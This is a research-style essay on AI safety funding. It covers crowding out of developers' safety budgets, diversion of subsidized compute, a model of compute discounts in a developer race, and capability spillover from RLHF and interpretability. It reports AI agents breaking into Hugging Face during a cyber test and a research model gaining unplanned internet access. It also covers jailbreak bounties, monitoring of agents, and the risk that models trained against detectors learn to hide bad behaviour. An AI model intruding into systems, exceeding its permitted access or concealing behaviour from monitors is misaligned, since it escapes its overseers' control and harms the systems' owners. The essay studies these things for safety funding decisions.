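Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If Anthropic divides its money the way it divides its computing, about $580 million of that went to safety, a rate of nearly $1.2 billion a year. The estimate is crude because safety research may need more staff and fewer chips than capability research, but it suggests that one developer's safety budget roughly equals the total Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026. Even a grant of $100 million to such a developer would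 be fungible in principle.

Anthropic also has ample cash. By Mowshowitz's reading of its stock-market filing, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A company with that much cash can fund any research it considers worthwhile, and in that case David and colleagues' formula gives a crowding-out rate close to one. Computing power is scarcer than cash. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of it and expects the company to need more.

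You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 92 times as much. Even if the share spent on safety had halved over those years, spending on computing for safety would have grown 46-fold. There is no comparable figure for safety's share in 2023, so whether it rose or fell is unknown.

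Information on staff is older and weaker. A rough outside estimate from 2023 was that OpenAI and DeepMind each had 5 to 20 safety researchers and Anthropic had 10 to 40. It put the combined safety spending of these three companies and the smaller Conjecture at about $32 million a year. That total covered only work on extreme risks and assumed that a researcher costs twice their salary, so it probably left out most computing costs. It is not comparable with the $1.2 billion above, but the gap is so large that safety spending must have risen a great deal.

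Publications are easier to count than staff. Judging by the titles on the companies' main research pages up to 2025, the share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But Anthropic puts much of its alignment work on a separate site, and no developer publishes most of its research on making frontier models more capable. Companies also hold back safety results. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, which discouraged researchers from starting some projects.

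Anthropic has also begun to report on its results. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. Results ultimately matter more than spending, but readers can't tell from them whether a developer has cut its safety budget because an outsider did the work.

### When developers pay outsiders

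Developers also fund safety research elsewhere, but the sums are small by their standards. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project equals a little over three hours of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026. An Anthropic fellow costs about $125,000 in stipend and computing over four months, so a hundred fellows would cost less than six hours of that spending.

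Such payments add to a developer's own safety work if the money comes from general funds, but replace some of it if the money comes from the safety budget. Public figures don't show which happens. The payments are small enough that a company probably wouldn't need to cut anything to make them. The mentors' time is harder to spare, though a fellowship also helps the company find people to hire.

A developer's own safety work can also replace work it pays outsiders to do. Anthropic pays members of the public to find jailbreaks in the safeguards that keep its models from helping with biological weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding them internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system reached this goal in October, after Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it ran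 from April to September. A developer that can do this has less need of outsiders, but Anthropic might keep the bounties because outsiders may find faults that its system misses.

Developers' payments to outside researchers can distort measures of crowding out. If a developer moves $10 million from its own safety team to a university, inside spending falls by $10 million and outside spending rises by the same amount. In the data, this looks like a crowding-out rate of one, although no outside funder has displaced any of the developer's spending.

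### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their offensive cyber skills. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. The company also began monitoring its riskiest work with a new system, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers.

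OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26 alongside an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, sets out further steps on security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, and had restricted the models' internet access.

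The 20% for monitoring can't be compared with the 20% promised to Superalignment, because it is added to the computing used by the work being monitored, while Superalignment's was a share of computing for research. If the monitoring covered a quarter of OpenAI's other computing, it would use just under 5% of the total. Most of that would also go to day-to-day operations. Watching agents with existing methods makes them safer to use but doesn't necessarily produce new safety research, so a developer's safety spending can rise sharply without any increase in its safety research.

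OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring, but the chips for it could still come from either capability research or customer use. Gan finds that taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking them from customers does not. In August, some clearly came from capability research, because OpenAI had stopped part of its training. Over a longer period, the company could make customers wait instead.

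Judged by computing alone, OpenAI's safety effort would appear to have grown in 2026, but changes to its staff in the same months might suggest the opposite. The *Financial Times* reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI then abruptly fired safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI replied with a memo to staff and a public statement.

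### Did outside funding cause any of this?

In late 2025 Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. This retreat does resemble crowding out, because philanthropists had been paying to train safety researchers, many of whom were eager to work on interpretability, and DeepMind could reasonably have left more of it to them. But the surge of interest in the field also had critics, including Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whom Transformer quotes calling it "misguided". DeepMind may have come to share such doubts, or may have wanted its researchers to work on something more useful to its products. If they moved to other safety work, DeepMind's total safety effort did not fall.

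The table sets out the possible causes of each change.

| Change | Explanations other than a subsidy | Could outside funding explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starves and disbands Superalignment, 2023–24 | Competition to launch products, the fight over Altman, the departure of both leaders | Unlikely, since outsiders had no access to OpenAI's unreleased models |
| DeepMind reduces some interpretability work, 2025 | Doubts about the method, commercial pressure | Possibly |
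| OpenAI reportedly disbands its preparedness team, July 2026 | Restructuring (OpenAI disputes that it happened) | Unlikely, since a developer must still assess its own models |
| OpenAI adds monitoring and pauses training, from August 2026 | The break-in, the Astra results, fear of regulation or lawsuits | No |
| OpenAI fires safety staff, autumn 2026 | A dispute over their conduct | No |

Competition is probably a cause of more than one of these. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Mowshowitz similarly takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Competition can keep safety budgets low for years even if philanthropists fund no safety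 research.

The strongest response in the record is to an accident. This fits Tsoy's model, in which costlier accidents lead companies to pay for more safety themselves, but one incident at one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

Over the longer run, outside funding and developers' safety spending have both grown enormously, so outside money has not entirely replaced developers' own. But spending could easily have grown this way even with a large crowding-out rate. Coefficient Giving's commitments are set to rise by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. If developers cut 50 cents for each of those dollars, and three of them shared the cut equally, each would spend $108 million less on safety than it had planned. At Anthropic that is about 0.6% of research spending, enough to lower safety's share from 6.6% to the 6% it reported, and nobody outside the company could have noticed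 the cut.

### What developers would have to disclose

A multi-year record of safety budgets would help, but incidents and competition would still affect those budgets at the same time as grants. Comparing topics is one way to separate these effects. Suppose a developer's budgets for interpretability and monitoring normally grow at the same rate. Outside grants for interpretability then rise by 10 units, while grants for monitoring don't change. If the developer's interpretability budget grows by 4 units and its monitoring budget by 8, the difference of 4 suggests a crowding-out rate of 0.4. Anything that affected both topics equally, such as a good year for revenue, cancels out.

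The comparison has two weaknesses. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in affects monitoring much more than interpretability, so its effect would not cancel out. The developer may also have moved 2 units from interpretability to monitoring. In that case, both budgets would otherwise have grown by 6, total safety spending would be unchanged, and the true rate for safety as a whole would be zero.

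This comparison would therefore need more detail than a rule against substitution requires. Developers would have to break down their safety spending by quarter and topic and list payments to outsiders separately. Funders would have to publish their grants by topic and date. A funder could make the comparison much stronger by choosing at random which of several equally good topics to fund first, since no incident could then have influenced the order.

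Computing is the part of a safety budget closest to being measurable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the kind of work, the user, the model and the data, and publish audited totals. They want the totals to verify a slowdown in capability research, but the same logs could show how much computing goes to safety. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat and estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. An error of that size may be small enough to verify a large slowdown, but it would be far too large to detect a change of 0.6 percentage points in safety's share.

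The definition of safety matters as much as the logging. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests rules for sorting a developer's computing. It would count doubtful cases as capability research, so that companies can't escape a limit by renaming projects, and treat work that uses little computing as negligible. Both choices make sense for a limit on capability research, but they would give a safety funder a figure that undercounts safety and largely ignores theoretical work. A steady undercount would do little harm to an estimate of the crowding-out rate, which depends on changes in spending. The paper also suggests dropping the separate category for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge, in which case the published totals would contain no safety figure.

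## Subsidized compute and where it goes

Computing power, or compute, may be the easiest part of a safety budget to measure, but it is also one of the easiest to divert. A researcher studying how a model represents deception loads the model onto GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), runs text through it and analyzes the results. A colleague trying to make the model better at programming can use the same chips and model, and much of the same code. Switching from one project to the other may only require pointing a training script at a different file.

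Compute is easier to redirect than most other research inputs. A benchmark for deception has little other use, and an alignment researcher reassigned to speeding up training will know that her work has changed. Cash is more flexible than compute, but receipts show what it bought, whereas a bill for 10,000 processor hours doesn't show what the processors ran. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) cite the "dual-use nature of compute" as a reason why a supplier can't dictate how customers use the compute it sells them, even if it knows everything about them.

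### From processor hours to model credits

Raw processor hours, on a shared cluster or through a cloud company, are the easiest form of compute to redirect. The recipient can use them to run any code, including code that trains a new model from scratch. The owner of the machines can see how many chips a job used and for how long, but has to read the code to learn what the job was for.

Hosted experiments leave grantees less room to divert subsidized compute to other work. On a service such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, the provider chooses which models people can fine-tune and what kinds of training they can do. A grantee could still train a model to write better code, but couldn't test a new model design. The training data also pass through the provider's systems, so the provider could compare them with the grantee's proposal.

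Credits for querying a finished model are the hardest to redirect, because the recipient can only send text and get text back, and can't change the model. They used to be of limited use for capability research, but agents have widened what they can do. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers cost, a $1,000 credit buys about 45 hours of research, and agents that can improve a safety method can probably improve a capability method too. The agents would still need chips for their experiments, so a diverted credit is worth most to a group that has its own.

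### What the programs allow and how they check

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has some of the strictest published rules on who can use subsidized compute. New outside applicants must already have an AI safety grant from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. CAIS lends researchers time on 256 A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. Running nonstop, these would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year.

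CAIS allows only projects that its staff have approved in advance on its cluster. It excludes work on general capabilities and work that makes models safer merely by making them more capable. Grantees with a full project have no limit on their total hours, but a single job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and the scheduling software gives low priority to jobs that need many GPUs. Lead researchers must report on their work at three review points a year, just after the big conference deadlines. Because CAIS runs the machines itself, it is well placed to detect people using the cluster for something else, and it temporarily or permanently suspends anyone it catches.

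CAIS has a broad idea of safety, though. The research it lists as supported includes a well-known attack on GPT-4's safeguards and a method for detecting malware on Android phones. A funder that cares only about controlling advanced AI might regard the compute hours spent on malware as wasted, but they were not diverted, because CAIS had agreed to support that research.

The Alignment Project offers compute alongside cash grants, which usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that helps fund the project, put the compute at up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, or about £83,000 for each of the first 60 projects if spread evenly. Independent researchers and teams at universities, nonprofits and start-ups anywhere in the world could apply if their work contributed to alignment or to keeping AI systems under control (UK AI Security Institute's *How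 to apply*). Applications have closed, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026.

Once a project is under way, the UK AI Security Institute mostly checks its results. According to the institute's document *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grantees typically have a monthly call with the researcher assigned to them and must declare any money they get from other funders. The institute normally pays cash a month in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones, and it reviews a final report. These are good ways to check whether a team did the promised experiments, but a team that finished them with half its credits could spend the rest on something else, and the institute might never learn of it from the monthly calls.

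The rule for equipment is looser. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* requires grantees to use any machine they buy with the grant on the project more than 50% of the time. A laboratory could therefore run unrelated work on it almost half the time, although it must deduct from its claim what the machine will still be worth at the end.

Some approved projects openly serve both safety and capabilities. A team at Stanford is studying an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose results should be easier to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the team will also test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance. Any resulting gain in AI capabilities would be a side effect of work the institute chose to fund.

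The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is much larger, and safety is only a small part of it. It gives researchers access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, says it has supported over 800 projects since 2024. NSF lists contributions including $24 million of computing from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. Anthropic contributed access to its models for ten researchers working on climate change.

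The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in January 2024, invited projects on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (Dillon, 2024, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*). The pilot's listed aims already included improving the accuracy of models, which is often capability research. The call that opened in May 2024 is much wider. Safety, reliability, security and privacy together make up one of its 13 focus areas, and creating open-source foundation models is another (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*). Researchers at American universities, nonprofits and government agencies can apply, as can small companies with federal grants.

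Someone who wants NAIRR computing for capability research has little reason to disguise it as safety research. Microsoft offered a separate $3.5 million in credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design (AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*). Britain also subsidizes both kinds of research. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) invited small and medium-sized companies to apply for up to £400,000 of cloud computing per project for AI research and development in general. That maximum is nearly five times the Alignment Project's average.

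NAIRR monitors projects lightly. Under the first call, researchers had to submit two updates of about two paragraphs each and a three-page final report, and make their results public. NAIRR doesn't pay for the research itself, so it expects applicants to have funding already (NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*). If an existing grant had set money aside for computing, NAIRR's compute frees that money for anything else the grant allows.

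OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers small credits for using their models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000, which last 12 months and work with any of its public models. Academics, research organizations and nonprofits can apply, and OpenAI wants them to study responsible deployment, the risks of AI or its effects on society. Anthropic offers similar credits to safety researchers, but not for unreleased models. Both companies run the models themselves, so they could compare a recipient's queries with the application, though for $1,000 a careful review might cost more than it saved.

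The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is more generous. OpenAI gives fellows a stipend, compute and mentoring, but no access to its internal systems. It expects them to produce a substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

### How much diversion there is

No documented case shows a grantee diverting safety compute in any of these programs. CAIS threatens to suspend offenders but doesn't report having suspended anyone. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that diversion is rare, because a final report or a monthly call would usually not reveal it. American academic computing relies on similar promises. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a national network of research computers, requires users to run only work consistent with their approved request.

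A funder could measure diversion fairly cheaply by reading the code of a random sample of jobs. If a reviewer read 60 jobs and found none out of scope, the funder could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all jobs were. Sampling by processor hours would be better, because a huge training run would then count for more than a five-minute test. The method works on a cluster that the funder controls. With cloud credits, the funder would have to make access to the code and logs a condition of the grant.

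### Cheaper compute for competing developers

Compute can be diverted only if the funder has restricted it to safety research, and many subsidies to developers have no such restriction. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies regularly make special deals with AI companies, citing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Such discounts make both capability and safety research cheaper.

Jensen and colleagues model what such discounts do to safety when developers compete. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it into X_s for safety and X_p for performance. These produce a level of performance p and a level of safety s:

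p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

The letters follow the paper and are unrelated to those in earlier formulas:

- α and β are how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. With β = 0.5, doubling X_p raises performance by 41%.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves s.
- A and B are how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

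The value s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with s = 9 avoids one with probability 9/10. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently. If two developers both have s = 9, the chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

The race is a lottery weighted by performance. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount d. If σ is the chance of no disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

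σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Higher performance raises q, but it also lowers σ when θ is positive. Each developer chooses the best split of its compute given what the others do.

Combining the two production formulas shows what happens if a developer simply does more of everything:

s = A·B^(−θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

Multiplying both X_s and X_p by m multiplies s by m^(α − θβ). The table works this out for α = β = 0.5.

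| θ | α − θβ | Effect on s of doubling both inputs | Increase in X_s needed to hold s steady when X_p doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | × 1.19 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | × 1 | × 2 |
| 1.5 | –0.25 | × 0.84 | × 2.83 |

For the two developers with s = 9, doubling all compute would reduce the risk of disaster from 19% to about 16% if θ is 0.5, and raise it to about 22% if θ is 1.5. In reality developers would also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues solved the full model by computer. They make four claims:

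- If developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them makes a disaster more likely when θ is above α/β, and less likely when θ is below it.
- If a disaster is costly to developers, a funder can make it as unlikely as it wants by making compute cheap enough for just one of them.
- If one developer is more productive at performance, the best one to subsidize depends on θ. With independent risks, a discount for the more productive developer is worse for safety than one for its rival when θ is low, and better when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better whenever θ is above –1.
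- If developers disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the one who thinks safety is harder, provided the disagreement is large enough. This does not hold when the risks are independent.

Subsidizing the better recipient can still be worse than subsidizing no one. In one of the paper's examples, when θ is high, subsidizing only the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing its rival or both, but subsidizing neither is safest.

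### Why a small discount can do harm

Suppose there are two developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5, A = 10 and B = 1, and compute costs 1 per unit. They differ only in what they would lose in a disaster. One would lose an amount equal to the prize, and the other, more careful developer would lose twice that. The table shows the model's solution for these invented values, assuming independent risks. The last column is what the funder pays, as a multiple of the prize.

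| Discount on all compute | Careful developer's chance of winning | Risk from careful developer | Risk from other developer | Risk of any disaster | Cost to funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 4.17% | 5.51% | 9.46% | 0 |
| 50% for the careful developer | 54% | 4.35% | 5.65% | 9.75% | 0.09 |
| 90% for the careful developer | 68% | 4.25% | 5.49% | 9.51% | 0.66 |
| 99% for the careful developer | 81% | 3.27% | 4.58% | 7.70% | 4.8 |
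| 50% for the other developer | 40% | 4.13% | 5.63% | 9.53% | 0.09 |

When the funder gives the more careful developer half-price compute, that developer more than doubles the compute it puts into safety. It also puts 76% more into performance, and with θ at 1.5 that increase outweighs the extra safety work, so its systems become more dangerous. Its rival, now behind, moves some compute from safety to performance and becomes riskier too.

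With a 99% discount, the careful developer is so far ahead that more performance would barely improve its chances. It puts 87% of its compute into safety, up from 52% without the discount. The rival has little to gain from competing, so it cuts its performance compute by about 40%, which makes its systems weaker and therefore easier to make safe.

But the large discount costs the funder almost five times what the prize is worth. Even the 90% discount costs two-thirds of the prize and leaves the risk slightly higher than with no subsidy. No AI safety funder could afford subsidies this large for a leading developer. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concedes that the result about very large subsidies isn't much help to anyone who can't provide one.

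Most surprisingly, the last row shows that a half-price offer does less harm if it goes to the less careful developer, because the careful one doesn't respond by cutting corners. Jensen and colleagues found the same in many, but not all, of their cases when they defined a careful developer as one that expects to lose more in a disaster. So the model gives little support to the idea that a funder should help whichever developer seems somewhat more responsible.

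### How far to trust the model

Jensen and colleagues solved their model for many combinations of values, concentrating on the ones they considered likely, and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. This is not a proof, so there could be exceptions among the values they didn't test.

The model also assumes that developers choose once, rather than over several years, and can't join or leave the race. Compute is the only input, so shortages of researchers or data don't limit anyone, and the prize is fixed. If developers also profit from better performance when they have no serious rival, a heavily subsidized leader has a reason to keep improving performance, and the claim about very large subsidies is no longer strictly true. Developers in the model care about safety only because they could lose money or the prize in a disaster, so a developer that cared only about safety would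 behave differently.

The value of θ matters most, and nobody has measured it for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which training models to be harmless scaled with model size about as well as training them to be helpful, which suggests that safety might keep up with performance. But refusing harmful requests is a small part of safety. Detecting misbehavior that an agent is hiding may get harder much faster as agents improve.

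Most of the recipients described above are also not competing with AI developers. If a university gets free GPU time, developers are unlikely to cut corners to keep up with it unless its results help a competitor. The greater concern with a university is that the compute will be diverted to other uses.

### A discount for safety work only

A safety funder would rather subsidize only safety compute. If the careful developer in the example gets half off X_s and pays full price for X_p, the risk of disaster falls from 9.46% to 9.01%, whereas half off everything raised it to 9.75%. The narrower discount costs the funder about 0.04 of the prize, less than half as much as the broader one.

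Some of the benefit still goes to performance. The careful developer buys 77% more compute for safety, but it also buys 21% more for performance, even though it pays full price for that. Because its systems are safer, a small increase in performance now adds less risk. Its rival also becomes slightly riskier, as it did when the discount covered everything. These side effects could be larger with a less favorable θ or a more aggressive rival.

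The discount works only if it is limited to safety work. If a developer can charge performance training to its safety account, it gets a discount on everything, and the risk rises to 9.75%. Whether the subsidy does good or harm could therefore depend on the developer's internal records of what each job was for. A free allotment of safety compute works differently. If it is smaller than the developer's existing safety budget, the developer can move its own chips to performance work, as with any earmarked gift of that size.

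Jensen's summary concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and that it is "probably much better" to offer discounts to developers that pass a safety audit. The auditor could then examine the finished system without working out what each job was for. The standard would have to be one that the developer wouldn't meet without the discount. If the developer was going to pass anyway, the discount just makes all its compute cheaper, which in the example makes a disaster more likely.

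## How safety research speeds up capabilities

Safety research can speed up capabilities even when a funder makes sure that all subsidized compute goes to safety, because other people can use the results, an effect called capability spillover. Methods that make a model more reliable also make it a better product. Engineers can use knowledge of how models work inside to train them better, and they can use tests built by safety researchers as training targets. A researcher who learned the field on a safety grant may also later use that knowledge on a capability team.

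The apparent size of the spillover depends partly on the definition of a capability. In a narrow sense, a model's capabilities are the things it can do at all. In a broader sense, they include how easily people can get it to do what they want. Much safety research aims to make this easier, so it also counts as capability research in the broader sense. The broader sense matters for the balance because developers earn more money from a more useful model, which they can spend on training the next one.

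### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step toward aligning more powerful systems. Open Philanthropy, a safety funder, gave OpenAI $10 million a year in general support for much of that time, so it may have paid for some of the work.

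A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to close this gap in its model GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
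2. GPT-3 gave several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A separate "reward model" learned to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that it earned higher scores.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

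InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. In tasks such as summarizing a document, it made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt told it to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse.

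RLHF added little capability in the narrow sense. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, and InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in removed most of this loss. RLHF did add a great deal of capability in the broad sense, though the RLHF training of the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made the models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They wrote that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, which is a commercial argument that doesn't depend on any interest in safety.

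### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were racing to compete. Some people in AI safety blamed RLHF research for this growth and competition. Christiano (2023) replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that the work had been worthwhile.

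Christiano argues that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate what a model does and train it toward what they rate highly. The method has known weaknesses: people can't always tell a good action from one that merely looks good, and a deceptive system might behave well until it is too late to correct. Before 2017, few researchers took an interest in these weaknesses because most thought the method was too expensive to work at all. Once it worked, they could study how it fails. Proposals for supervising stronger systems, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, use many of the same components.

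Christiano thought that RLHF was still not very important to AI companies' revenue, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have developed RLHF once it was worth the trouble. His wild guess was that this work and some early training of language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in those years, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have done some harm, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly, with less time to study systems close to the dangerous level.

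A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed with almost all of this. The commenter thought that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that imitation would have needed far more work to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, which had made earlier chatbots fail. The commenter also said that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. Christiano instead credited ChatGPT's success to its convenient interface, free access and several years of progress that the public hadn't noticed.

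They had two comparisons, and neither was very good. In 2022 OpenAI released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference modest, but OpenAI may also have changed other things, including the training data. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot nicknamed Sydney, apparently trained without RLHF. The critic judged it too erratic to be a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

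The two sides came closer when they put numbers on the effect. The critic thought ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, or 2 to 5% of a 2023 total that the critic put at $200 to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate. He guessed that very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money went more directly toward building such systems. The critic also gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's view implies that RLHF accounted for a small part of his one to four weeks.

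These are guesses, but they measure both effects in weeks. RLHF helped the balance if developing it early moved safety research forward by more weeks than it moved capabilities forward. Christiano concedes that there is a good argument that it didn't move safety research forward by much. Most of the follow-up work performed poorly on models the size of GPT-3 and only began to work on later ones, so researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

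Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research works by making things happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. Both points seem right, but they also mean that nobody can defend RLHF just by saying it was inevitable, because then its benefits were inevitable too.

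### Interpretability as a training method

Interpretability long seemed much less prone to this problem. Soon after ChatGPT's release, one advocate of avoiding spillover could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Since then, researchers have begun to use interpretability to train models as well as to inspect them. One technique from 2025, preventative steering, adds an unwanted trait to a model's internal activity during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn that trait.

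In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire went further and used a model's internal signals to teach it to make fewer false claims (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims written by a smaller model, Gemma 3, against the web. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict the verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and Gemma learned from the scores.

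The trained Gemma model was 58% less likely to make a false claim than the original when the probes were running and chose the best of 32 attempted fixes. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Inserting the fixes into the text as Gemma wrote made its later claims more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the fixes themselves accounted for 13.

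For capability research, the cost matters more than the 58%. Scoring a fix with a probe was about 90 times cheaper than having Gemini do it. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Other tasks usually need an expensive judge. If probes can replace the judge, developers could use reinforcement learning for many more kinds of work. Prasad and colleagues present their method as general, with false claims as a first test. They have tried it on only one fairly small model, so its performance on a frontier model is unknown.

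Reducing false claims is partly a safety gain and partly a capability gain. One proposal divides truthfulness into honesty (reporting what the model believes), calibration (reporting it with the right confidence) and accuracy (believing true things), and counts only accuracy as a capability. On that view, a retraction is mainly a safety gain, since Gemma only has to recognize that it is unsure, while a correction also takes capability because Gemma has to produce the right answer.

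Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the larger ambition of controlling what a model learns from each piece of training data. In its example, a model trains on mathematics written in pirate slang, and the developer uses interpretability tools to keep the mathematics and discard the slang. The same control could stop a model from learning to deceive. It could also let a developer get more out of the same data and computing, and Goodfire expects dramatically better returns to scale. The company offers customers a platform for designing models this way, according to its *Our Series B*. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also uses interpretability to study training data and shape what a model learns from it.

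Using interpretability for training could also make it less useful for safety. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* warns that a model under pressure to satisfy a detector may keep the bad behavior and learn to hide it. To avoid this, Goodfire ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which the training can't alter. The probes could still detect false claims in the trained model afterward. This result is encouraging, but a model that gets facts wrong is a much easier case than one that is trying to deceive its developers. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another.

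### Tests that become targets

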